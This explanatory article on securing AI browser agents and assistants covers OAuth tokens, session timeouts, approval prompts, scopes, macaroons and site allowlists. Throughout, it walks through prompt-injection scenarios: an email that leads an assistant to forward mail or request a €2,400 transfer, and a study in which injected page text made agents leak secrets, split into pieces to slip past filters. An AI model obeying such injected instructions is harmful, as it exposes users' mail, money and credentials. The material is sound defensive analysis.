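Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says that its consumer product let agents act in users' other applications. In March the company found an intruder in its systems on Amazon's cloud, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and shut those systems down. In April it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. One token appears to have given access to the Google Workspace of Vercel, which hosts websites. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's own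 settings appear to have let the employee do this.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter their Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's systems. The attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel told the affected customers to replace these. Neither company explains how a token issued to an application led to control of the whole Google account.

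Trend Micro traces the break-in at Context.ai to an infection with the Lumma infostealer in about February, an infection that neither company mentions. If Trend Micro is right and the infostealer took cookies from a service that bound them to a device, binding might have helped before the attacker reached any customer's token.

Whether DPoP would have protected the customer tokens depends on where Context.ai would have kept the key. An agent has to work while the user is away, so the vendor's servers need to use the key without the user's help. The simplest arrangement is to store the key in the same database or cloud account as the token. DPoP would then have changed very little, because an intruder who could read the token could probably also read the key and copy both to their own computer.

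A vendor can instead keep its keys in separate hardware, or in a service that signs requests without releasing the keys. The intruder could still have requested signatures while inside Context.ai's systems, if they controlled a server allowed to request them. But stolen tokens would have stopped working once the company shut those systems down. The intruder took the tokens before the shutdown, and neither company says when the intruder used the Vercel token. If that was after the shutdown, a key kept this way would have stopped them. Otherwise, it would only have forced them to work through Context.ai's servers, where each signature request could leave a record.

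Context.ai's agents also acted through another company's service, which the statement doesn't name. If that company held the keys, an intruder with Context.ai's access to the service might not have needed a token. They could have asked the service to act for a user, and it would have supplied a valid proof.

Binding is most useful against partial leaks, in which a token gets out but the key doesn't. A server may write complete requests to a log that many employees can read, or someone may copy a database of tokens while the keys are elsewhere. If the tokens are bound, whoever obtains them can't use them, or can use them for only a few minutes.

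### When the device is a server

In a cloud browser, such as the ones dots and Muse use, DBSC would tie the user's mail session to the vendor's machine. This would stop a thief from using a copied cookie elsewhere, but an intruder who controlled that machine could still use the session there, as malware on a laptop can.

Many cloud browsers may not get even this much protection yet. In the Chromium source code that Helme quotes, DBSC is on by default only on Windows, while servers often run Linux. A virtual machine may also have no physical security chip, only a software imitation that the host computer controls. Google is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware. These would let more devices use binding, but a software key is easier to copy along with the cookie.

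Binding does help keep the cloud browser separate from the user's own. A vendor might copy the cookies from a user's laptop to its server to spare the user a second login. With DBSC, the copies would soon expire, so the user would have to sign in to the cloud browser, creating a separate session. The mail service could end that session without signing the user out on the laptop.

The mail service could not determine from the keys which of the two sessions was in the cloud. DBSC protects privacy by using a different key for each session and not disclosing what kind of device holds it. To apply stricter rules to cloud agents, a service would need the vendor to identify them in some other way.

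## Time limits, re-authentication and revocation

A device-bound session can still run for weeks on a vendor's server. Services limit this by ending sessions after a set time, asking users to prove their identity again, and cancelling credentials early. Engineers designed these controls for a person who sits down at a computer, works and eventually leaves.

| Control | What it does | What a request that passes it shows |
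|---|---|---|
| Overall (absolute) timeout | Ends the session a fixed time after the last login | Someone logged in within that time |
| Inactivity timeout | Ends the session after a period without requests | Something has used the session recently |
| Re-authentication | Makes a signed-in user prove their identity again | The user's means of login were available just now |
| Step-up | Requires a newer or stronger login before certain requests | The login is recent or strong enough for this kind of request |
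| Transaction confirmation | Shows one specific action for approval | Someone approved those details |
| Revocation | Cancels a credential before it expires | Nobody has cancelled it yet |

Only transaction confirmation concerns the action itself.

### What NIST recommends

*Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025), sorts logins into three levels and gives session limits for each. At the lowest level, it recommends that sessions last at most 30 days and makes an inactivity timeout optional. At the middle level, which requires two factors, it recommends a maximum of 24 hours after login and one hour without activity, though a service must set some definite overall limit. The highest level requires a new login after 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes without activity. The 14-day mail session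 in the running example would fit only the lowest level.

NIST says periodic re-authentication is meant to confirm that the user is still there and has not left without logging out. Constant prompts encourage workarounds, so in its usability guidance NIST advises services to keep logins few and to alert users about two minutes before an inactivity timeout. At NIST's middle assurance level, a user whose session timed out only because of inactivity may resume it with just a password or a fingerprint.

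The obvious way for users to get around a session timeout is to let their assistant log in by itself. A strict timeout could therefore lead them to give the assistant more lasting access than a lenient one would.

### Keeping the session busy

Let T be the overall timeout, I the inactivity timeout, and t the time from login to the last request before a gap longer than I. The session lasts

min(T, t + I).

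Under NIST's middle level, the overall limit is T = 24 hours and the inactivity limit is I = 1 hour. A person who signs in at nine in the morning and stops work at five stays signed in until six in the evening. If an assistant in the same browser checks the mail every half hour, the session lasts until nine the next morning, fifteen hours longer, although nobody is at the computer.

NIST defines the inactivity timeout by activity "from the subscriber", meaning the account holder, so an assistant's requests arguably should not reset it. But the mail service can't distinguish the assistant's requests from the account holder's. If the daily summary were the only activity, a one-hour timer would end the session at about eight each morning. A vendor could prevent this by having the browser load a page every fifty minutes, or about 29 times a day, but the timer would then measure only whether the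 vendor's server was working.

The overall timeout still works because activity does not extend it. It limits how long an assistant can continue before someone logs in again, which helps if the user goes on holiday or forgets about the assistant. It gives little protection to a user who signs in every evening. At seven in the morning the session is only eleven hours old, and the assistant can still use it to act on the stranger's email.

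The calendar connector has no such limit, because it keeps obtaining new access tokens. An OAuth extension partly solves this. As Bertocci and Campbell (2023) explain in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, an access token can record when the user last logged in, and this time stays the same when the application renews the token. On day 90, the connector's token may be a minute old but record a login from day 0. The calendar service could accept that token for reading events but require a login from the past week for changing them.

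### What a fresh login proves

A new login is usually good evidence that the user is present, but with an assistant this depends on the login method. Some dots can sign in through a password manager without asking the user at each visit, so a renewed password login may involve nobody. A one-time code sent by email has much the same problem if the assistant reads the user's mailbox. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* warned of an injected comment that would send the agent to Gmail for a password reset code. A passkey that requires a fingerprint on the user's phone is much better evidence that the user is present.

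Even then, the fingerprint doesn't show that the user chose the next request. Suppose the mail service requires a fresh login before anyone creates a forwarding rule. At seven in the morning the assistant follows the instructions in the stranger's email, opens the settings page and reaches the login prompt. The user is asleep, so the assistant stops. At nine the user finds a request to sign in to the mail service instead of the summary. Sessions often expire, so the user signs in, and the assistant creates the rule.

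The prompt delayed the attack by two hours and also delayed the summary. It would have been more effective if it had warned the user that someone was trying to forward their mail to an unfamiliar address.

### A bank transfer under two rules

The protocol that Bertocci and Campbell describe, published as RFC 9470, standardizes step-up for OAuth. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an €84 electricity bill through a connector to their bank. An injected instruction makes the assistant request a transfer of €2,400 to a stranger instead. If the bank requires a login from the past five minutes for transfers, the following happens:

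1. The connector sends the transfer request with its access token.
2. The bank refuses because the login behind the token is too old. Its reply states the maximum age, 300 seconds.
3. The connector sends the user to the bank's login page.
4. The user signs in, and the bank issues a new token that records the time.
5. The connector repeats the request with the new token.
6. The bank sees a recent login and makes the transfer.

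The bank's reply can specify how recent and how strong the login must be, and which scope the application lacks. The protocol has no field for the payee or the amount, so the user may see only an ordinary login page and assume the login is for the electricity bill. The new token isn't tied to one transfer, so unless the bank adds another rule, the assistant can use it for a different transfer within the five minutes.

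European payment rules take another approach. According to Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, they require the authentication code for a remote payment to be linked to its amount and payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. One way to do this gives the bank's app on the user's phone a secret key k and computes

code = MAC(k, payee, amount, n),

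where MAC is a keyed function like the HMAC in form tokens, and n is a number the bank uses only once. The bank holds the transfer, displays "€2,400 to J. Marsh" in its app, and pays only if it receives the code for exactly those details.

| What the assistant does | Fresh login | Payee and amount confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests €2,400 for the stranger | Bank pays | Bank pays only if the user misses both the name and the amount |
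| Gets approval for the €84 bill, then requests the €2,400 transfer | Bank pays | Bank refuses, because the code doesn't match |
| Pays €84 to an account named in a forged bill | Bank pays | Bank pays unless the user notices that the payee is wrong |

Transaction confirmation lets the user catch a bad designation only if they have something to compare it with. In the last row, the user approves the payee and amount, but the payee came from the forged bill, and few people know their electricity company's account number.

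Kodathala and colleagues add that the approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't reach, a condition that matters more for assistants than for ordinary banking. If the bank showed its question on a web page in the agent's own browser, the agent might click the button itself, as Hossen's agents did when they approved access for a stranger. The text of the question must also come from the pending transfer, not from the agent's description of it. A passkey doesn't ensure this, because it can sign a code for a particular payment but doesn't display the payment, so the user sees whatever the page shows.

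RFC 9470 is useful for requests whose details don't matter much, such as opening a list of past payments. Banks that also want a request to carry the details of a transaction can combine it with other OAuth extensions.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Researchers studied this question in browsers and phones before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some of the older findings. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people looked at the permissions an app requested at installation, and few understood them. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs more or less automatically when the dialogs look familiar. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings was more encouraging because it found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

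Agents ask users for approval far more often than browsers do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve actions while the agent works. They note that one request to reorganize code can lead to dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code.

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

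Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a classifier that reviews each action before it happens. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

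Developers may be more careful at work than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The testers who reached fifty prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also benefits commercially from agents that run longer without interruption. These points make the exact rates uncertain, but they can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

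Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but a careful reviewer might do the same, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they read some requests, though they may be rejecting poor work rather than danger. Their settings are more informative. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

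*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same habit in reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for an informed decision. For example, a prompt might show a routine command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

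### Writing a better prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They had 80 volunteers each review twelve requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

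| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Prompts that gave more information worked considerably better. Stating the combined consequence, such as the agent having built the attachment from raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows ranges from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even the best prompt let through about one unsafe request in four, and it took twice as long to answer as the short prompt.

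These reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. The tasks differed, but the frequency of bad requests probably explains much of the gap. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and reviewing them was the participants' whole task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones while working on something else. Everyday use of an assistant is more like Anthropic's test, but with even rarer attacks.

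People may also stop checking without noticing. In its initial study of everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that this happened often, though it interviewed or observed only 12 people. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 participants on deception through an agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

It also matters who writes the approval prompt. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when separate, trusted software wrote the description from the action. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it didn't measure how well people would do, but even a careful reader will approve the wrong action if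 the description is false.

A service or vendor therefore has good reason to ask for approval rarely, to give full details when it does, and to reserve these requests for actions that are hard to undo. The difficulty is deciding which actions those are. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that requiring approval for every step also removes much of an agent's value, because users can't start a large task and walk away.

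### Watch Mode and what replaced it

By contrast, OpenAI's early browser agents required the user to stay present on sensitive sites. In Operator, its first such agent, OpenAI made "Watch Mode" compulsory on high-risk sites such as email. In the later ChatGPT agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Watch Mode switched on when the agent worked in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account. The agent then paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI's Atlas browser had a similar pause on sensitive sites, such as bank websites.

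Watch Mode fixed the inactivity timeout by applying it to the user instead of the session, so an assistant couldn't prevent a timeout with its own clicks. However, a user who is active and has the right window open may still not be paying attention. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Nolan, complained at the launch of Atlas that its main defense seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the agent.

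The system card also reports that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of all cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in 100% of tests with financial transactions. These tests concerned the agent's own mistakes. They did not measure whether users read the requests or whether an injected instruction could stop the agent from asking.

OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent and scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that their successor, ChatGPT Work, can run for hours. In July its cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or pay for anything, but it can now do both, even when the user isn't watching.

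Users now confirm certain actions instead of watching the assistant work. OpenAI says that, by default, the cloud browser asks before visiting a new website and asks again in the chat before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse. For site tools, the ready-made functions that some websites offer, OpenAI has ChatGPT state what sensitive information it will send, where and why, immediately before sending it. An earlier approval of the website or task doesn't count. This is close to confirming a single transaction, although OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model or separate software writes the description.

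Anthropic has further reduced its reliance on human approval. In August it made the automated check, which lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, the default in Claude Code for most paying individuals and teams. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, criticizes commercial agents for offering AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and notes that users can't always control these checks.

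### Rotating refresh tokens

Refresh tokens need a different kind of time limit, because the user isn't there to log in again. RFC 9700, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2025 security guidance for OAuth, describes rotation, in which each refresh token works only once:

1. The connector presents refresh token R1 to the calendar's login server.
2. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. It cancels R1 but records that both belong to the same grant.
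3. If R1 appears again, the server concludes that two parties have copies. It can't tell which one is the thief, so it cancels R2 as well.
4. The user has to reconnect the calendar.

Suppose a thief copies R1 at noon on day 3 and uses it at once. The thief receives R2 and can use the calendar until the connector presents R1 at seven the next morning, 19 hours later. The server then cancels the thief's refresh token, though the thief's last access token may work for up to another hour. If the connector uses R1 before the thief does, the thief gets nothing, and the attempt exposes the theft.

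RFC 9700 requires refresh tokens to be either rotated or bound to a key for applications that can't keep a secret, such as mobile apps. A connector on a vendor's server normally has its own secret to present with the refresh token, so rotation is optional there.

None of this detects an injected instruction, because the connector still uses R1, R2 and R3 in order, one each morning, and no second copy appears. RFC 9700 also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. That would cut off a connector that no longer runs, but a daily summary that the user has forgotten about still counts as use, just as an assistant's requests keep a browser session active.

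### Revocation and shared signals

Revoking a grant cancels its refresh token at the login server, but an access token already issued may keep working until it expires. Many services check an access token by verifying its signature, without contacting the login server. If the user revokes the calendar grant at 7:10, a one-hour token issued at 7:00 may therefore work until 8:00. The service can avoid this by checking each token with the login server, a method called introspection, but this requires an extra request.

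Single sign-on adds another gap because, as NIST notes, the session at the login provider and the session at each website end independently. Signing out of the provider leaves the websites signed in. Signing the cloud browser out of only one website can be worse after an injection, because the browser is still signed in at the provider and the assistant may be able to click "Continue" and return without a password.

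The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is meant to close such gaps. Two companies agree to notify each other of security events, such as the end of a user's session or a password change. When one learns of an event, it sends the other a signed message, and the recipient decides what to do. NIST mentions shared signaling as an aid to monitoring sessions for fraud.

An assistant's vendor that detected an injection could use this to have the mail service end the session within seconds. Signals from the mail service to the vendor may be even more valuable, because a mail service that notices a strange forwarding rule can end its own session but can't delete an instruction from the assistant's memory. Both uses require someone to detect the attack and an arrangement between the two companies. The standard events mostly concern sessions, credentials and devices, so a vendor might learn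 that a session had ended without learning that its assistant was the cause.

### Cleaning up after an injection

If the user in the running example discovers on day 5 that the assistant obeyed the stranger's email, the order of the cleanup steps matters, because a scheduled run partway through could undo the earlier ones.

1. **Stop the assistant.** End any running task and pause every scheduled one, including tasks the user doesn't remember creating.
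2. **End the browser sessions.** Clear the mail site's data in the cloud browser, and do the same for any login provider it uses. Clearing the data deletes the browser's copy of the cookie, but a stolen copy may still work, so the user should also choose "sign out of all devices" at the mail service if it offers this.
3. **Revoke the grants.** Do this in the calendar service's own settings, where the user can also see other applications with access. Disconnecting the calendar in the assistant may delete the vendor's copy of the token without cancelling it.
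4. **Remove what the assistant stored.** Check memory, instruction files and saved documents, and abandon the old chat.
5. **Undo changes in the accounts.** Look for forwarding rules, new guests, shared links, recovery addresses and newly approved applications.
6. **Replace exposed secrets.** Change any password or key that appeared in the mail the assistant could read, starting with those that can reset others.
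7. **Reconnect only what the task needs.**

People are most likely to miss the changes in their accounts. The mail service applies a forwarding rule itself, so it keeps sending copies to the stranger after every session has ended and every token has expired. An application that the assistant approved for the stranger has its own grant and refresh token. The user has to find and remove each of these separately. The bank's email that the assistant forwarded on day 3 is already in the stranger's inbox.

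## Narrowing what the assistant can reach

The last cleanup step, reconnecting only what the task needs, would have helped more on day 0. A morning summary requires reading recent mail, but not sending mail, changing settings or opening messages from years ago. If the assistant's credential had allowed only reading, the mail service would have blocked any attempt to forward the bank's email, whatever the stranger had persuaded the model to try.

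Websites and login servers can narrow a credential in several ways. Limits on cookies mostly control which servers receive them, while limits on tokens can also control what the holder may do.

### Which servers receive a cookie

A browser returns a cookie without a Domain attribute only to the exact host that set it, under the IETF cookie specification that the organization's steering group, the IESG (2025), approved as a proposed standard. If the server adds "Domain=site.example", the browser also sends the cookie to every subdomain, such as blog.site.example.

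Subdomains can also interfere with each other. The blog's server can set a cookie for the whole domain, which the browser will then send to mail.site.example. The mail server can't distinguish that cookie from one it set itself. An attacker who had broken into the blog could try to plant a session cookie for their own mail account. If this worked, the assistant would save any new draft in the attacker's account, as in a forged login.

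Starting a cookie's name with "__Host-" prevents this. A browser accepts such a cookie only if it arrives over a secure connection, has no Domain attribute and applies to the whole host. In a December 2015 notice to Chromium's developers, Emily Stark wrote that the proposal makes cookies "slightly less terrible".

The Path attribute limits which requests carry a cookie, but it doesn't stop other services on the same host from using that cookie. A browser sends a cookie with the path "/mail" only with requests for addresses under "/mail", so a photo album at "/photos" on the same host doesn't receive it. The same-origin policy ignores paths, though, so a script in the photo album can load a page under "/mail" with the cookie attached and read the result. A page at one path can also set cookies for another. The IETF therefore tells sites not to rely on paths to protect services on the same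 host from each other.

Even a perfect boundary between hosts would not help the user in the example, because the inbox, the "Send" button and the settings page are usually on the same host. To make links from other sites work safely, the specification suggests that a site issue two cookies, one for reading and one for making changes, and ask the user to log in again if the second is missing. This division would be more useful here, because a mail service could sign an assistant's browser in with only the reading cookie.

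### Partitioned cookies

Some services, such as a shop's support chat, are embedded in other companies' websites. With an ordinary cookie, the chat company can recognise the same visitor in every shop that uses its service. A partitioned cookie prevents this because the browser stores it under two keys, the host that set it and the site in the address bar. Google's *Cookies Having Independent Partitioned State (CHIPS)* explains that the browser will not send a cookie set inside one shop when the same chat appears in another, or when the user visits the chat company's own site. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari all support partitioned cookies, but each service has to request them because some services break if a browser partitions their cookies automatically.

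Partitioning limits what an embedded service can learn, but it doesn't restrict an agent, because the agent can open each site and act there directly. A similar approach would still suit assistants if the browser keyed cookies by task as well as by host. An agent comparing television prices would then start without the mail session that the morning summary uses.

### Scopes

Scopes limit what an application may do as well as where. Google's list for applications that use Gmail shows how wide they can be. It includes the following:

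| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Full access | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send mail, but not delete it without using the trash |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send mail |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings |
| gmail.metadata | View labels and headers, but not the text of messages |
| gmail.labels | View and edit the labels themselves |

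With gmail.readonly, an assistant could write the summary but not forward the bank's email. It could still read every old message in the account, including any that contain passwords or medical results. No scope on the list covers only the messages under one label.

A cautious user might want the assistant to write drafts but not send them. Google lists no scope for that either, since gmail.compose also allows sending. The assistant's vendor would have to enforce that limit itself.

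Scopes are also hard to narrow because the user approves them when connecting the account, before most of the tasks exist. A general assistant therefore has reason to request any scope it might later need. With incremental consent, an application requests each scope when a feature first needs it. An assistant would start with read access and request permission to send only when the user first wanted a message sent.

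Requesting permissions as they are needed is better than asking for everything at the start, but the assistant's permissions only accumulate. A user who approves sending mail for one birthday invitation has usually approved it from then on. An injected instruction can also trigger a request. The user would then see an accurate request for permission to send mail, with no sign that a stranger's email had prompted it.

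Google also has scopes that work only while the user is running an add-on, a small program inside Gmail. These scopes suit an assistant that helps with the message on the screen, but not one that works while the user is asleep.

### Requests with the details written in

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives two examples of requests that a scope expresses poorly: transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant, and reading one directory and writing to one file. Under the standard, the application sends a structured description of the access it wants. The description has a type, such as "payment initiation", and can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data, a particular resource and the servers where the token should work. A service can add its own fields, such as an amount or a mail label. The login server shows the request to the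 user and, if the user agrees, issues a token for that access.

Developers have to write these requests with care because each description in a request covers every combination of the actions and data it lists. A description that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate descriptions.

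Naming the server protects against a service that misuses the tokens it receives. If a calendar tool receives a token that works only there, it can't use that token to read the user's files elsewhere. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires this restriction. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), an analysis of MCP's July 2026 version, counts the restriction as partial protection against token theft, since a thief may still be able to use the token at the server it was meant for.

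An application can also request a token that covers less than the user approved. A connector platform could hold a broad grant and obtain a narrow token for each task without asking the user again. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, though, that the user's original approval stays the same. Anyone who controls the refresh token can request full access later, so the platform has to keep that token away from the model.

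The standard doesn't define types for mail, calendars or files, so each service has to design its own. Applications currently depend on separate agreements to know which types a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for them to look this up. An assistant that connects to hundreds of services would need to handle hundreds of different sets of types.

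### Macaroons

The methods described so far require the login server to issue every narrower token. A macaroon is a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a bearer token with a list of conditions, called caveats, that every request must meet.

It relies on HMAC, the keyed function that some sites use for form tokens. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with the identifier id and the signature

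s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

To restrict the macaroon to reading, the holder adds a caveat and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action is read").

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add another caveat in the same way, with s₁ as the key. To remove the first caveat, they would need s₀, which nobody can feasibly calculate from s₁. The mail service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the last signature with the one it received and check that the request meets every caveat.

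A caveat can also require recent proof from another service, for instance that the user hasn't revoked the permission. The mail service would then reject any request without that proof.

Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older certificate systems could express much the same restrictions, and that the advantage of macaroons is speed and ease of adoption. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, and a thief can use a stolen one within its limits. Madden (2024) gave the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them in a talk on macaroons. A mail service that wanted to support assistants from many vendors would probably find RFC 9396 an easier choice.

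### One label, read-only, for ten minutes

The assistant in the example reaches the mailbox through a browser session. Suppose the user replaces that session with a connector and creates a label called "Summary" for messages the assistant may read. The choice of credential determines how much the assistant can still access.

| Credential | Messages | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Whole mailbox | Nearly everything the user can do | 14 days |
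| Read-only scope | Whole mailbox, and settings | Reading | One hour per token, renewable |
| Detailed request | "Summary" | Reading | Ten minutes, if the service issues such short tokens |
| Macaroon | "Summary" | Reading | Ten minutes |

With a macaroon, the morning would go as follows:

1. The vendor's platform holds a broad macaroon for the mailbox. The model has no access to it.
2. At 7:00, before the model reads anything, the platform adds three caveats: the action must be reading, the message must have the label "Summary", and the time must be before 7:10.
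3. The platform uses this narrower macaroon for every mail request the model makes during the task.
4. If the model tries to forward a message, the mail service refuses because the action isn't reading. If it searches for old password emails, the service refuses because they lack the label.
5. At 7:10 the macaroon stops working. The next morning the platform makes a new one.

The platform has to choose the caveats before the model reads the mail. If the model chose them afterwards, the stranger's email could influence the choice.

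How much the label helps depends on which messages receive it. If the user's filter labels all new mail, the model will still read the stranger's message and the bank's. If it labels only mail from the user's employer and their child's school, the stranger's message usually won't reach the model, and neither will the bank's. A filter that looks for words like "delivery" in the subject line is weaker because a stranger can write those words.

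The ten-minute limit helps least, because the model could follow the stranger's instructions at 7:01. It does make a stolen copy useless after 7:10 and prevent a later task from reusing the access.

### Signed-out browsers and separate profiles

Browser agents often can't use these tokens because many websites have no way to issue them. A user can instead limit which sessions the agent has.

The strictest arrangement gives the assistant no access to the user's logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* listed a logged-out mode among the browser's safeguards. In that mode the agent ignored existing cookies and, according to OpenAI's launch material as quoted by Willison, could not sign in to an account without the user's specific approval. An injected instruction to open the user's mail would have led only to a login page. The mode suited tasks such as comparing public prices,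 but it couldn't have summarized the user's inbox.

Even when signed in, the Atlas agent also could not use saved passwords or autofill data, run code, download files or reach other applications on the computer. It could not read or write ChatGPT's memories, which removed one way for an injection to persist. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, users could hide particular pages from ChatGPT, which kept those pages out of its browser memories.

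OpenAI's Atlas browser is no longer available, according to the company's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. OpenAI's built-in and cloud browsers still offer some isolation, because their cookies are separate from those in the user's own browser. The user can sign the agent in to a shop in one of these browsers and leave it signed out of the bank.

Separate browser profiles protect only the sessions they keep away from the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes describe a March 2026 update that gave each of a user's ChatGPT accounts its own browser profile. This separated work cookies from personal ones, but an agent in the work profile still shared all of that profile's sessions with the user. Copying sessions between profiles also undoes the separation. When Atlas was about to close, OpenAI advised people leaving it to treat cookies and session files as sensitive data.

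### An account for the assistant

An assistant can also have its own account at a service, as a human assistant would. The user shares one calendar or folder with that account and uses the service's ordinary sharing controls to set whether the assistant may read or change it. The user can stop sharing without ending any of their own sessions.

This arrangement also lets the service recognise the assistant's requests, record them separately and apply stricter rules to them. The service still can't distinguish requests that came from the user's task from those that came from a hostile message.

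Many services let people share a document but not, say, a shopping account or a medical record, and services that charge for each account may charge for the assistant's. If several people share files with the assistant's account, one of them may be able to ask it about another's files. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy, in Siu and colleagues' sense, because it has permissions that the person asking lacks.

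### Which sites an agent may read or change

A browser can also limit an agent to certain sites for the length of a task. For a train booking, it might keep one list of sites the agent may read and a shorter list of sites where it may also click and type. An instruction injected into a travel blog could not then make the agent open the user's mail, because the mail site would be on neither list.

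Google's Chrome security team described a design of this kind in December 2025 under the name "Agent Origin Sets". A separate check, without access to page content, determines whether a new site is relevant enough to add to the set. Anthropic's extension for Chrome took a simpler approach when its pilot began in August 2025. Users could grant or withdraw Claude's access site by site, and Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services. OpenAI's cloud browser relies on its default prompt before each new website.

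Removing a site from the first list keeps its contents away from the model. Removing it only from the second list prevents changes there, but the agent can still send what it reads to any site on either list, because loading a page also sends information. For example, the agent can request a page whose address contains a sentence from the user's mail, and the server that receives the request can record it.

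### How an agent leaks what it reads

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this type of leak in *Silent Egress*. They built a small agent that automatically fetched any web address in the user's message, and they put a secret, such as an access key, in the text the model could see. The user always asked for a summary of a page. The page contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" by requesting an address on the attacker's server that included the secret.

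The researchers placed the instruction in four parts of the page: the title, the hidden description, the body and the text of a link. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The attacker's server received a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. These included 238 of the 240 runs where the page's instructions called for the whole secret at once, and 185 of the 240 where they called for pieces. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

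Sending the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. The researchers found sensitive data in the first request in 96.7% of runs that sent the secret whole and 26.3% of runs that split it. A filter that inspects one request at a time might miss four characters that look like part of a tracking code.

They then tested defenses against the simplest version, which had succeeded every time.

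| Defense | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Telling the model never to follow web content | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Allowing requests only to four listed domains | 0% |

The list of domains worked even though the agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, because software outside the model blocked the request. Three other filters also scored zero, but those results mean less. One rejected addresses containing words such as "collect", which appeared in the attacker's address. Another looked for random-seeming strings, and the agent stopped trying to send anything when it was active. Lan and colleagues think the model avoided such strings in those runs, but a filter outside the model shouldn't change what the model attempts.

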